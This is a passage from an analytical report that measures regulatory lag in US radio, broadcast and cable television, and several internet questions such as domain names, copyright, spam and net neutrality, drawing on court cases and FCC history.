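Hazlett agreed with Coase about the policy but not about the history. His evidence includes a lawsuit from the months of disorder. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, had built an audience at 990 kilocycles. In September 1926 another Chicago station, Oak Leaves, moved to within 40 kilocycles of it, and the *Tribune* sued in state court. Judge Francis Wilson issued an injunction on October 9 and confirmed it on November 17. He reasoned from older law on trade names and water rights that a station acquired a right to a wavelength by spending money and time building an audience on it. He ordered Oak Leaves to stay at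 least 50 kilocycles away from WGN. The Federal Radio Commission adopted the same 50-kilocycle separation for local stations the following year.

Hazlett argues that lawmakers knew about property rights in frequencies and rejected them. On December 8, three weeks after Wilson's ruling, Congress passed a resolution that made broadcasters sign away any claim to own a frequency. Hazlett describes the 1927 Act as a bargain that protected established stations from newcomers and gave politicians influence over a powerful medium. The commission's early choices fit this account. In April 1927 it declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, although that would have relieved the crowding, because listeners would have needed new sets.

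Hazlett also argues that Hoover let the disorder grow to get his statute. Hoover had said he would welcome a test case. After Donovan's opinion, nearly all the broadcasters urged him to arrange a voluntary truce, and he refused. He had held four annual radio conferences but held none in 1926. These are good reasons for suspicion. Hazlett's other point, that Hoover did not appeal the Zenith ruling, is weaker because Zenith was a criminal case that ended in a finding for the defendants, and American prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal. Hoover could still have brought a new case in another court and relied on the Intercity decision.

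It is less clear that Oak Leaves prompted Congress to act. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) cites Charlotte Twight's finding that Congress had begun moving towards a law months before the ruling. It also describes a January 1926 bill by Senator Robert Howell, who wanted to force any claim of a vested right into the open "now, and not 25 years from now". The historian Hugh Aitken, who is more sympathetic to Hazlett, conceded that the case for Oak Leaves' influence relied heavily on a single state court decision, though people in the industry discussed it widely.

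Hazlett's reading could shorten radio's lag in two ways. If Oak Leaves was the solution, the lag ends in November 1926 instead of February 1927, and falls from 6.3 years to 6.0. If Hoover's improvised system already counts as working governance, the lag ends with his reallocation in the spring of 1923, about two and a half years after KDKA, and the months from July 1926 to February 1927 become an interruption to a working system. This second claim has some merit, because Hoover's system did allocate frequencies and keep interference down. But Hoover was refusing licences that an appeals court had said he must grant, and the system collapsed when one company challenged it. It lacked the secure authority that working governance requires.

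Moss and Fein accept that lawmakers understood the property option but dispute the motive for rejecting it. They find in the legislative record a persistent fear that a few owners would control political speech. Hoover told Congress in 1924 that no person or group should be able to decide what Americans heard. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, someone could start another, but if it bought the broadcasting stations, there would be no room for more. Tradable rights might have ended the interference but also made that kind of monopoly permanent.

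Moss and Fein point out that the 1927 Act also barred foreigners from holding licences. Established stations had little to gain from this, because it shrank their pool of potential buyers, so it fits badly with the idea of a bargain. But their case rests largely on what politicians said in public, and Moss and Fein admit that nobody may ever be certain of the motives. The results also seem closer to Hazlett's account. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933, while the big networks prospered.

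If Moss and Fein are right that lawmakers mainly wanted to stop a few companies from dominating the air, Oak Leaves does not count as the date when radio was brought under control, because a court that protected whoever arrived first would have done nothing about concentration. The 1927 Act is still the right date for legal power, but the commission did not use that power against concentration until the network rules of 1941, and the Supreme Court did not confirm that it could until 1943.

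### Sixty-seven years to an auction

The government gave away licences from the beginning, usually after hearings in which rival applicants argued about who would serve the public better. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) lists attempts to charge for licences that go back to 1927. The House passed a bill for licence fees in 1932. Leo Herzel, then a law student, proposed auctions in print in 1951, eight years before Coase. The FCC charged fees in the 1970s until the courts made it refund the money. In the 1980s Congress let the FCC replace hearings with lotteries for many licences, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for about 1,400 mobile telephone licences.

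Congress authorised auctions of spectrum licences in 1993. The first began on July 25, 1994, 67 years after the Radio Act of 1927, and raised $617 million in five days. The 1993 law excluded radio and television stations, and Congress did not extend auctions to most new commercial broadcasting licences until 1997. Hazlett explains the delay partly by the value of free licences to politicians. The Constitution limits their direct control over what stations broadcast, but a station that owes its licence to a hearing has reason to cooperate with them.

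These 67 years are not comparable to radio's 6.3, because the regulator had secure authority throughout and the time went into replacing one way of using it with another. Counting from Herzel's article instead of the Act would give 43 years. In either case, changing a settled system of regulation was far harder than creating it had been.

### Radio's lag under each milestone

All the lags below run from KDKA's broadcast on November 2, 1920.

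| Milestone | Date used | Lag in years | Other dates someone could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | August 13, 1912: Radio Act of 1912 | −8.2 | September 1921, first licence class for broadcasting (0.9) |
| Secure authority | February 23, 1927: Radio Act of 1927 | 6.3 | May 1943, Supreme Court upholds the network rules (22.5) |
| Working governance | November 11, 1928: general reallocation of stations | 8.0 | Spring 1923, Hoover's channels (2.5); spring 1927, stations sent back to old frequencies (6.5); May 1933, *Nelson Brothers* (12.5) |
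| Lasting settlement | November 11, 1928, confirmed ten years later | 8.0 | As for working governance |

The date for working governance is the most debatable. The commission was already giving orders in 1927, but it had one confirmed member and no engineers of its own, and it was mostly restoring Hoover's assignments. In November 1928 it applied its own plan to the whole industry, including the largest companies. If working governance also requires that a major company has lost in court, the date is 1933.

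The case for dating secure authority over radio to 1943 depends on what counted as radio's main use. In 1927 the main use was broadcasting by individual stations. NBC was only a few months old, and the Act already let the commission make special rules for stations in networks. Ten years later, network stations had most of the broadcasting power at night. A forecaster who treats network broadcasting as the main use would therefore more than triple the time radio took to come under secure authority.

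## Broadcast and cable television under the same regulator

In 1960 an American household might watch a station through an aerial on its own roof or through a cable from an aerial on a nearby hill, and the programmes were often identical. The FCC had written rules for broadcast stations before they could sell advertisements, but twelve years after the first cable systems opened, it still maintained that it had no power over them. Broadcast and cable are the closest comparison among the four histories because they had the same regulator and much of the same content.

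### Television waited for permission

The Radio Act of 1927 and the Communications Act of 1934 both defined radio communication broadly enough to include pictures, so nobody could legally send television over the air without a licence. The FCC licensed television stations only as experiments and barred them from carrying sponsored programmes. A station without sponsors had no income, so the FCC controlled when television could become a business as well as who could broadcast.

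The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) owned the NBC network and made receivers. It launched television at the New York World's Fair in 1939 with a speech by the president and a line of sets, some of which needed a separate radio for sound, according to the FCC's *Golden Age, 1930's through 1950's*. RCA had spent more than $9 million developing television, according to Long's *Television Network Development*, and it asked the FCC to let experimental stations sell advertising. An FCC committee had warned in May 1939 that a premature decision could freeze the technology at an early stage. The FCC refused the request in November.

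The risk of freezing the technology came from the way television works. A transmitter sends each picture as a series of lines, and the receiver has to redraw them in step with the camera. A set built for one company's system may therefore be unable to show another's broadcasts. The company that sold the most sets first could establish the national standard without anyone having chosen it.

The FCC overlooked this danger when it tried a compromise in February 1940. It allowed stations to carry some advertising from September but did not tell them which technical system to use. RCA soon began a sales campaign. Four days after its advertisements appeared, FCC chairman James Fly announced a new hearing, which he blamed on RCA's promotion, and the FCC suspended the rule (Radio and Television Today, 1940). Senator Lundeen of Minnesota asked for an investigation and doubted that anyone had ever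 given the FCC such authority (Motion Picture Herald, 1940). In May the FCC withdrew its approval altogether and promised full commercial service as soon as the industry's engineers agreed on one system.

The radio manufacturers' association, with the FCC's help, then set up the National Television System Committee. Its members met 60 times and worked 5,000 hours, according to the FCC's *Seventh Annual Report* (1941). By March 1941 the engineers agreed on almost everything. NBC and CBS now wanted to start later, but the FCC rejected their reasons in its *Television Report, Order, Rules, and Regulations* (1941). On April 30 the FCC adopted the committee's standards, including 525 lines to a picture and 30 pictures a second. It also required each station to broadcast at least 15 hours a week and limited each owner to three stations.

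Commercial television service began on July 1, 1941. NBC's New York station showed a baseball game from Brooklyn and an advertisement with a watch face and a moving second hand. Radio and Television Today (1941) listed the price of the advertisement as $4.

Udelson's *The Great Television Race* (1982) describes the wait as a stalemate that held back television's expansion and put its future at risk. But the wait also produced a better service. The standards proposed in 1940 had 441 lines and a timing signal so unreliable that interference often made the picture disappear. Engineers fixed the timing signal only a few weeks before the March 1941 hearing.

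Television's lag from first commercial service to working governance is therefore zero, but the FCC chose when that service could begin. An agency that can block a service until its rules are ready will always have a lag of zero or less, however slowly it works. RCA's launch came roughly two years before July 1941, but that time was spent waiting for permission, so it counts as regulatory delay rather than lag.

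### The freeze of 1948 to 1952

The war stopped the production of television sets in the spring of 1942, and by September 1944 only six commercial stations were still broadcasting, each for four hours a week. Once materials were available again, American factories made 6,476 sets in 1946, more than 178,000 in 1947 and more than a million in 1948.

The FCC had twelve television channels to assign, all in the very high frequency (VHF) band. By the autumn of 1948, stations on the air were interfering with each other. On September 30 the FCC stopped processing applications for new stations, which held up 420 proposed stations, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV* (2002). The FCC meant the freeze to last a few months, but it lasted three and a half years. When it ended, the United States had 108 stations and half the nation was without television, according to Time's *TV Thaw*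 (1952).

Part of the delay came from an argument about where to put new stations. The FCC wanted to open the ultra high frequency (UHF) band, which had room for many more channels, and to mix UHF and VHF stations in the same cities. Hardly any existing sets could receive UHF, and UHF signals did not travel as far as VHF signals, so a UHF station would reach fewer viewers and struggle to sell advertising against VHF stations in the same city. The DuMont network, the weakest of the four, proposed keeping the two bands in separate cities to give manufacturers a reason to build UHF sets. That required moving 20 stations already on VHF, which the FCC refused to do.

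Colour television caused the rest of the delay. Senator Edwin Johnson, who chaired the committee that oversaw the FCC, wanted the agency to settle the question of colour first. The FCC expected the hearings to last about three weeks, but they took a year. In October 1950 the FCC approved a CBS colour system whose broadcasts existing sets could not show. The Korean War then interrupted production, and by the time materials were available again the CBS system was out of date.

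The FCC finally adopted its plan, the Sixth Report and Order, on April 11, 1952. It assigned 2,053 stations to 1,291 communities, reserved 242 of them for education, and added 70 UHF channels. The plan spread VHF stations across every state, even where a large city in a neighboring state could have used the channel. The television engineer Stuart Bailey complained that the FCC had given "square miles priority over people".

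DuMont had been right about UHF. Of the 163 UHF stations that went on the air from 1952 to 1956, 72 closed (Harris, 1978, *A Survey of Cable Television's Past, Present and Future Challenges*). The freeze also helped CBS and NBC, because most of the stations that existed before it had affiliated with them. Long finds that they had no competition in all but 12 of the 63 areas with television. ABC and DuMont could not fill enough hours to qualify for the lower rate on AT&T's network cables. AT&T charged $39.50 a month per mile for eight hours a day, but $69 for two hours a day bought by the hour. ABC and DuMont complained to the FCC, which took no action. DuMont stopped national broadcasting in 1955.

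The FCC had said repeatedly that it wanted "genuine and healthy competition" in television, but the two companies that already dominated radio came to dominate television too. This was a poor result by the FCC's own standard, but the FCC was still able to govern the industry. Hundreds of applicants with money to spend waited three and a half years because the FCC told them to, which Hoover could not have made radio stations do in 1926.

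### Cable grew in the gaps

A cable operator put a tall aerial where reception was good, amplified the signals, and sent them by wire to households that paid a joining fee and a monthly charge. Bajkiewicz's *Cable Television, Regulation of* cites a study that places the first system in either Mahanoy City, Pennsylvania, in 1948 or Astoria, Oregon, in 1949. The study dates the first subscription system to Lansford, Pennsylvania, in 1950, but the FCC's history mentions tests of cable there in 1948. Counting from 1948 fits the usual account, but no exact day is available, so cable's lags are accurate only to the nearest year. Counting from 1950 would shorten each lag by two years.

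Hills created the first demand for cable, and the FCC's decisions added to it. Harris argues that the 1952 plan left gaps in coverage that nobody wanted to fill with a local station, and that local businessmen filled them with cable. By his account, about half of the 34 million homes with television in 1956 could not receive all three networks over the air. The histories of broadcast and cable television are not independent, because some of the rapid growth that made cable hard to ignore by the late 1950s was a side effect of how the FCC had governed television.

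Broadcasters at first liked cable because it enlarged their audience. This changed in the mid-1950s, when cable operators began using microwave links, chains of radio relays that could bring in stations from distant cities. A local station could then lose viewers to a big-city station more than 300 miles away.

### A wire needed no licence

In *Frontier Broadcasting Company v. Collier*, broadcasters asked the FCC to treat cable companies as common carriers, which it already regulated. A common carrier, such as a telephone company, transmits whatever its customers send. The FCC refused in April 1958 because, according to the trade magazine *Broadcasting*, cable operators rather than subscribers chose which signals to transmit.

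The FCC also doubted that its power to license broadcasters covered cable systems, since they put nothing on the air. In its *Silver Anniversary Report* (1959), the FCC told Congress that it had no basis for jurisdiction over cable systems "as common carriers or otherwise". By then, some 700 systems served more than 500,000 subscribers.

A booster was a small transmitter that picked up a distant station and rebroadcast it to a valley with poor reception. Local nonprofit groups built many of them, and by some estimates a thousand or more were operating in the late 1950s. All of them were illegal because they used the air without a licence. The FCC ordered several in Washington State to shut down in 1956, but an appeals court made it reconsider. A cable company in the next valley could do the same job for profit without the FCC's permission, because it sent the signal by wire.

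The FCC was also reluctant to control cable. In April 1959 it accepted that cable was hurting some local stations, but said it could not tell when the harm threatened a station's survival. It also thought it wrong to keep signals out of a town where people were willing to pay for them. It decided to ask Congress for two limited powers: to make cable systems get a station's consent before carrying its programmes, and to make them carry the local station if that station asked.

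Congress passed no cable statute between 1959 and 1968, yet in 1968 the Supreme Court found that the Communications Act of 1934 gave the FCC enough authority to act. The early delay in regulating cable was therefore partly the FCC's choice, and the years after 1959 are weak evidence of how fast it could write rules.

### Control through the radio link

The FCC influenced cable without claiming power over it, by licensing the microwave links that cable systems used to receive distant stations. These links needed a licence because they used the airwaves. Carter Mountain Transmission Corporation applied to build one to serve cable systems in three Wyoming towns, and the local station, KWRB-TV, objected. In 1962 the FCC refused the licence, but told Carter Mountain that it could apply again if the cable company agreed to carry KWRB's signal and not duplicate its programmes.

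The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Carter Mountain Transmission Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1963). Carter Mountain argued that the FCC was regulating a cable company without authority, and that it had asked Congress for that authority and failed to get it. The judges replied that the FCC could consider how Carter Mountain's customer would use the link, even if its decision indirectly affected that customer. The refusal had reversed the FCC's 1959 conclusion that economic harm to a station was no legal ground for refusing a link.

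The FCC turned the case into a general policy. In December 1963 it proposed conditions for every microwave company that supplied a cable system near a local station, according to *Idaho Microwave Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*. The cable system would have to carry the local station, and could not show the station's programmes from another source within 15 days before or after the local broadcast. While the FCC considered the proposal, it granted new links only to applicants who accepted the conditions voluntarily.

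The FCC adopted rules for cable systems fed by microwave in 1965 and extended them to all cable systems in 1966, arguing that cable was interstate communication by wire. It also required a hearing before systems in the 100 largest television markets could bring in distant stations, except for services that already existed on February 15, 1966.

A cable company challenged the FCC, and in June 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's authority over cable in *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* In *United States v. Midwest Video Corp* (1972), the Court summarised that ruling as allowing the FCC to regulate cable at least as far as this was "reasonably ancillary" to its responsibilities for broadcasting, meaning where its work on television required it. According to *Midwest Video Corporation v. United States*, an appeals court decision in the same dispute as the 1972 case, the 1968 ruling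 covered the duty to carry local stations, the ban on duplicating their programmes and the limit on distant signals in large markets.

These rules covered cable's main use, which was still relaying broadcast stations, and the FCC had been enforcing them. The ruling arose from an order that stopped companies from sending distant signals into a community until the FCC had held a hearing. In 1970 a federal appeals court considered, in *Bucks County Cable Tv Inc v. United States*, whether the FCC had applied its cable rules fairly to one operator. June 1968 is therefore the best date for both secure authority and working governance at the federal level, about 20 years after the first cable systems.

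### Town halls acted first

Cable companies have to run their wires along streets that towns control. Most towns gave one company a franchise, a permit with conditions attached. Companies bid for it by promising channels and public services, and paid the town a fee. Bajkiewicz reports that state courts in the late 1950s and early 1960s generally treated cable systems as public utilities, because the systems used public land, and allowed local governments to regulate them. Until 1984 local authorities set cable prices and often had a say in which channels a system offered.

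This looks like working governance of cable's main use about eight years before Southwestern Cable. Local government also suited the size of the industry. The FCC's 1959 figures work out to roughly 700 subscribers per system, and the largest systems had about 10,000. A town council that set the price for 700 households was dealing with all of that company's business in the town.

Nobody can date local franchising for the country as a whole, which is its main weakness as evidence. One town might have had a detailed franchise in 1955 and the next a one-page permit in 1965. Some states later took over the job, and Massachusetts set up a commission for cable alone. Towns also had a financial reason to be lenient, since they collected a share of the revenue of companies they had protected from competition. In 1968 the FCC noted that cable tended to develop as a local monopoly and said all levels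 of government had to find ways to protect consumers. In 1970 it proposed limiting franchise fees to 2% of revenue.

Local franchising also could not settle whether a cable system could bring in a station from another city, which was what worried broadcasters. Councils wanted their residents to have more channels and had little reason to protect a station's advertising income. The right date for the part of cable that crossed local boundaries is still 1968, but a date around 1960 is reasonable for prices and service, which gives a lag of about 12 years.

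### The rules of 1972 and their removal

The FCC's *Cable Television Report and Order* (1972) replaced the 1966 rules with a much larger set. A cable company now needed a federal certificate before it could open a system or add a broadcast station to one. The rules set how many distant stations a system could carry, based on its market size, and required systems in the larger markets to provide channels for the public, schools and local government. They also set technical standards and requirements for the franchises that local authorities granted.

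The FCC took most of this apart within eight years, and the courts removed some of the rest.

| Rule | Introduced | Ended | Who ended it | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry local stations | 1965 | 1985 | Appeals court | 20 |
| Limits on distant stations | 1966, relaxed 1972 | 1980 | FCC | 14 |
| Limits on pay films and sport | 1969 | 1977 | Appeals court | 8 |
| Exclusive local rights to syndicated programmes | 1972 | 1980 | FCC | 8 |
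| Channels for public access | 1972 | 1979 | Supreme Court | 7 |
| Federal certificate | 1972 | 1978 | FCC, which substituted registration | 6 |
| Most franchise standards | 1972 | 1977 | FCC | 5 |

Two of the court defeats restricted the authority the FCC had won in 1968. In 1977 the appeals court in Washington struck down the pay-television limits in *Home Box Office, Inc. v. FCC*. Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court held that the public-access rules treated cable companies as common carriers, which the FCC had no power to do. The FCC's own 1958 argument that cable companies were not common carriers counted against it in that case.

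Rules can govern an industry even if the agency soon withdraws them. The FCC enforced its cable rules with secure authority from 1968, and cable companies obeyed the limits on distant stations for more than a decade, at considerable cost. Ignoring these rules would make cable look ungoverned until 1984, even though operators were applying for certificates in 1973.

The FCC's withdrawal makes the next milestone, a lasting settlement, harder to date. The 1966 version of the federal rules lasted six years and the 1972 version eight, so neither lasted ten. The settlement arguably dates from 1968, because the FCC and local governments shared control of cable on the same legal basis from then until 1984, though little of the federal side remained by 1980 except the duty to carry local stations. The FCC had by then dropped its certificates, most of its franchise standards and its limits on distant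 stations.

### Were the cable rules for viewers or broadcasters?

The two rules in the table above that lasted longest both protected local stations from competition, and much of the record fits that pattern. Harris reports that broadcasters went to the FCC for help after they failed to control cable through lawsuits. In its 1972 order, the FCC stated that one aim of its programme was to maintain the existing structure of broadcast television. The order also drew on an agreement between the cable association, two broadcasters' associations and a group of programme suppliers. No viewers' organisation was a party to the agreement.

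The law also pushed the FCC to favor television stations. The 1968 ruling tied its power over cable to its responsibilities for broadcasting, so a rule that helped stations was easier to defend in court than one that helped cable customers. The FCC did not regulate cable prices before 1992.

The Wyoming case is the best evidence on the other side. About 74,000 people lived in the area KWRB served. If the station had closed, 40,000 of them would have had no television, because running cable to rural homes cost too much. About 24,000 more lived in towns with cable and would have had to pay for television they had been getting free. Protecting the station protected these people too, at the expense of cable subscribers who wanted a better choice of programmes. KWRB might not have closed, though. It had lost money every year, but its losses were shrinking.

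That argument does not apply well to the 100 largest markets, where the FCC restricted distant stations most severely. Few people in a big city would have lost their only station because of cable. The rules may have helped struggling UHF stations there, but those stations were struggling because of the FCC's own 1952 plan. In the large markets, the charge that the FCC was protecting broadcasters at viewers' expense seems largely right.

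In 1979 the FCC published a study finding that cable had not harmed the growth or income of local stations, and partly because of this it dropped more of its cable rules in 1980. But the FCC had been restricting cable since 1966, so the lack of harm might mean that the restrictions were unnecessary or that they had worked.

### Congress writes a cable law

Congress passed the first federal statute on cable in October 1984, about 36 years after the first systems began operating. According to the FCC's history of cable regulation, the Act divided powers among federal, state and local authorities. Local governments could still grant franchises, but Congress limited the fee they could charge to 5% of revenue. It also took away most of their control over prices, letting them regulate the basic price only where viewers could receive fewer than three broadcast signals over the air, which exempted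 nearly every system.

Subscriptions grew quickly, and in many communities prices rose much faster than inflation. Congress reversed itself in 1992 and told the FCC to write price rules for systems without effective competition. Local authorities applied these rules to the basic service. Operators responded by moving channels out of the basic package, and Bajkiewicz finds that people generally paid more than before for the same number of channels.

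The 1992 Act also put into law the two powers the FCC had decided in 1959 to ask for. A local station could now insist that a cable system carry it, or negotiate payment for its programmes instead. Cable companies challenged the duty to carry local stations, as they had done successfully in 1985 and 1987, but this time the duty was set by statute and the courts upheld it.

Congress changed direction on prices again in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which ended federal control of prices for most channel packages after March 31, 1999. Local authorities can still regulate the price of basic service where there is no effective competition.

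Prices swung back and forth, but the division of labour from 1984 has remained. Local or state authorities grant franchises within limits that Congress sets and the FCC administers. The 1992 and 1996 Acts amended this system without replacing it, so 1984 is the most defensible date for a lasting settlement.

### The lags side by side

Television's lags run from July 1, 1941, and cable's from 1948.

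| Medium and milestone | Date used | Lag in years | Other dates someone could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television: first rule | February 1927: Radio Act of 1927 | −14.4 | June 1934, Communications Act (−7.0) |
| Television: secure authority | February 1927: Radio Act of 1927 | −14.4 | May 1943, Supreme Court upholds the network rules (1.9) |
| Television: working governance | July 1, 1941: commercial service under FCC standards | 0.0 | April 1952, Sixth Report and Order (10.8) |
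| Television: lasting settlement | July 1, 1941 | 0.0 | April 1952 (10.8) |
| Cable: first rule | 1959 at the latest: FCC limits on stray signals | 11 at most | 1948, town permission to use streets (0); 1965, first FCC rules written for cable (17) |
| Cable: secure authority | June 1968: *Southwestern Cable* | 20 | About 1960, state courts back local regulation (12); 1984 Act (36) |
| Cable: working governance | June 1968: FCC rules enforced and upheld | 20 | About 1960, local franchising (12); 1992, first federal price rules (44) |
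| Cable: lasting settlement | October 1984: Cable Act | 36 | 1968 (20); 1999, end of most federal price control (51) |

Cable's first rules limited the radio signals that leaked from its wires and did not cover programmes or prices. In 1959 the FCC told Congress that cable systems already had to obey these limits, though it said it could not otherwise regulate them. It did not say when the limits first applied, so cable went without a rule for at most 11 years.

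Television's lag is zero only if the standards and licences of 1941 count as the system that mattered. Someone who thinks the main task was to serve the whole country could argue for 1952, since before then the FCC had no workable national plan and half the population had nothing to watch. That date gives television a lag of 10.8 years, still about half of cable's 20. The two lags are roughly equal only if television is dated to the 1952 plan and cable to the local franchises of about 1960.

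## The internet, one question at a time

The Federal Radio Commission could reorganise American radio in one day in November 1928 because every station needed its licence and the main complaint was interference. Nobody needs a licence to open a website, and the internet carries letters, shops, films, gossip and threats. A regulator can have firm control over one of these and no power over the rest. Effective governance depends on a technology's main use, and the internet has never had just one. No single figure therefore describes how long the internet took to govern, and claims that it went ungoverned for three years, or for thirty, may each be right about some part of it.

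### Starting the clock in 1995

Until 1995, much American internet traffic crossed NSFNET, a network that the National Science Foundation funded and whose rules barred commercial use. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Coyne, 2026) describes how the government handed this infrastructure to private companies that year and lifted the ban. The foundation shut down NSFNET's main long-distance links on April 30, 1995, and the lags below are measured from that date.

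The 1995 start is looser than the one for radio and television, because it does not mark the first commercial service. A company near Boston called The World began selling dial-up access to the public in late 1989. But it had few customers, and a business could not count on reaching them across a network that prohibited commercial use. Amazon and eBay both opened within five months of the shutdown. Starting from 1989 would add about five and a half years to each figure, which would leave the internet's questions in the same order but make its governance look slower compared with radio's. The 1995 start probably makes European lawmakers look slightly faster than they were, since companies in Britain and the Netherlands were selling access by 1993.

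Laws on fraud, copyright and obscenity already existed in 1995 and applied online from the first day, so for most questions the lag to the first rule is negative. The dates of the first rule written for the internet and of working governance are more informative than the date of the first rule that applied.

### Names, copying and children's data

Between September 30 and October 28, 1998, the United States gained an institution to manage internet names, a law on children's data and a law on online copyright.

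A domain name, such as example.org, stands in for a computer's numerical address. Someone has to keep the master list, or one name could lead to two places, much as two stations could once occupy one frequency. In the mid-1990s the engineer Jon Postel managed much of the system under a Defense Department contract, and the company Network Solutions registered names ending in .com under an agreement with the National Science Foundation.

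The Clinton administration wanted to move the management of domain names out of government. It chose the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private nonprofit founded in California on September 30, 1998, and the Commerce Department signed an agreement with it that November. Network Solutions refused to accept ICANN's authority until November 1999. ICANN required sellers of domain names to include an arbitration clause in every customer's contract. In January 2000 an arbitrator used the clause for the first time, to take worldwrestlingfederation.com from a man who had tried to sell it to the wrestling company.

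No statute gave ICANN this power. It governs by contract, and the Commerce Department supervised it until October 2016, when the department let its own contract with ICANN expire. A lag of 4.5 years to working governance seems fair, because ICANN's rules bound the dominant seller from November 1999 and the basic design has lasted more than 25 years. Domain names have never had secure authority if that requires a public body acting under a statute.

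The Copyright Act of 1976 clearly covered copying by computer, but judges disagreed about who was legally responsible for it. In 1993 a federal judge in Florida held the operator of an online bulletin board liable for *Playboy* photographs that his users had posted, although he said he had not known about them. Two years later a judge in California declined to hold an internet provider directly liable for messages that merely passed through its computers.

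The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which President Clinton signed on October 28, 1998, settled most of this. A service that hosts users' files does not owe damages if it does not know that they infringe copyright and promptly removes them when the owner complains. The Act also banned tools for breaking copy protection. In February 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that Napster, a file-sharing service with tens of millions of users, had to stop its users from exchanging music they had no right to copy. Napster shut down its network that July. People went on copying music through other services, so the date marks when courts could control a major company, not when piracy ended. It gives copyright a lag of 5.8 years.

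The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, began policing online privacy before Congress passed a law on it. In August 1998 it used a general ban on deceptive business practices, dating from 1938, to accuse GeoCities, a popular host of personal web pages, of misleading people about what it did with their data. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act followed on October 21. It requires sites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC's detailed rule under the act took effect in April 2000.

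The FTC's first fines under the Act were small, and big penalties took longer. In September 2006 the social network Xanga paid $1 million after the FTC found that it had opened 1.7 million accounts for people who gave an age under 13. Google paid $170 million over YouTube in September 2019. Xanga was a large site at the time, so 2006 is the best date for enforcement against a major company. That is 11.4 years after the starting date, compared with 3.5 years for the statute.

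### Spam, a law that arrived and did little

In 1994 two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement for their immigration services to more than 5,500 online discussion boards. Unsolicited advertising then spread to email, and by 2003, according to Coyne, 36 states had passed laws against it. Twenty-two of them required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line so people could filter the messages out, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware went furthest, requiring advertisers to get permission first.

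Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, 8.6 years after the internet's commercial opening. It banned deceptive subject lines and required every email advertisement to include a physical address and a way to unsubscribe. It also overrode most state spam laws, except where they dealt with deception. California's permission rule was due to take effect on January 1, 2004, the day the federal Act came into force.

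Coyne reports an estimate by MX Logic, which sold email filters, that 97% of spam in 2004 still broke the new law. Its business gave it an interest in a high figure, but nobody seriously claims that spam declined. The Act gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce it and gave recipients no right to sue. Senders could also move abroad, and AOL saw a 10% rise in spam from overseas.

Coyne blames the belief that nobody could govern the internet, and she thinks Congress threw away useful state experiments. Her second point is stronger. Congress had already banned unsolicited advertising by fax in 1991, and the courts upheld the ban because senders were shifting costs onto recipients. The same reasoning fits email. But spammers were harder to trace than fax advertisers, who needed a telephone line, because spammers could use hijacked computers in other countries. Coyne accepts that the states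 might not have solved the problem.

Private companies did more to fight spam. Filters now hide most of it from users, although it still makes up nearly half of all email. In November 2008, two network providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, without a government order, and worldwide spam temporarily fell by more than half.

Spam is better treated as an open case, meaning that only a minimum for its lag is known. The FTC brought its first cases under the Act in April 2004, so a lenient count would have working governance of spam begin after nine years. That seems too lenient if almost all the messages in question broke the rules and their senders had little to fear.

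### Carrying the traffic

Network access has an unusual history because the United States governed it from the start and then stopped. In 1995 most households that were online connected by telephone. Telephone companies were common carriers, so they had to connect a call to any internet provider the customer chose. FCC decisions from 1980 also required the largest telephone companies to offer their lines to rival data services on equal terms. The main way of getting online therefore already had working governance when the clock starts.

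The Telecommunications Act of 1996 separated "telecommunications services", which carry messages and count as common carriers, from "information services", which process or store them and escape most regulation. A broadband connection does some of both, and Congress did not specify which it was. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Hundt and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, contains conflicting views on much of the Act, but its contributors agree that the technology soon overtook the Act's categories.

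The FCC spent the next two decades changing its mind about net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow down or favour particular websites and services.

| FCC decision | What the courts did | Were federal net neutrality rules in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 2002: cable broadband is an information service | Supreme Court upheld it, June 2005 | No |
| 2008: Comcast must stop interfering with file-sharing | Appeals court overturned it, April 2010 | No |
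| 2010: providers may not block or unreasonably discriminate | Appeals court struck down both bans, January 2014 | November 2011 to January 2014 |
| 2015: broadband is a telecommunications service | Appeals court upheld it, June 2016 | June 2015 to June 2018 |
| 2017: repeal | Appeals court upheld most of it, October 2019 | No, from June 2018 |
| 2024: rules restored | Appeals court suspended them, then struck them down on January 2, 2025 | Never |

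Two of these defeats involved legal questions that had already come up with cable television. In the Comcast case the FCC claimed a power "ancillary" to its other duties, as it had successfully done for cable in 1968, but the judges found no duty in the statute close enough to support the claim. In 2014 the FCC lost because it had treated providers like common carriers while still classifying them as something else. The Supreme Court had struck down the public-access rules for cable in 1979 on nearly the same ground.

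The 2015 order solved that problem by changing the classification. It survived because judges at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024, and the federal appeals court in Cincinnati then read the 1996 Act for itself and held that broadband is an information service. The consumer groups that lost decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

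Opponents of the rules note that providers did not start blocking websites on any scale after June 2018, so the rules may not have been needed. Supporters reply that companies were being careful while the issue was in court and while California had its own net neutrality law, which another appeals court upheld in 2022. Both could be true. For the lag, it matters more that the FCC had the rules ready each time and lost the legal basis for them. Broadband access remains an open case at the federal level, at least 30 years after the first cable-modem services of 1996. The 2015 rules had a court's approval for two years, but three later decisions undid that, so it is a poor candidate for secure authority.

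### Harmful content in America

Congress acted on harmful content sooner than on any other internet question. The Communications Decency Act, part of the Telecommunications Act, became law on February 8, 1996, a little over nine months after this report's start date for the internet. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison for sending "indecent" messages to anyone under 18 or displaying "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Civil liberties groups sued at once, and a panel of three federal judges in Philadelphia blocked the provisions that June, before anyone had gone to prison under them.

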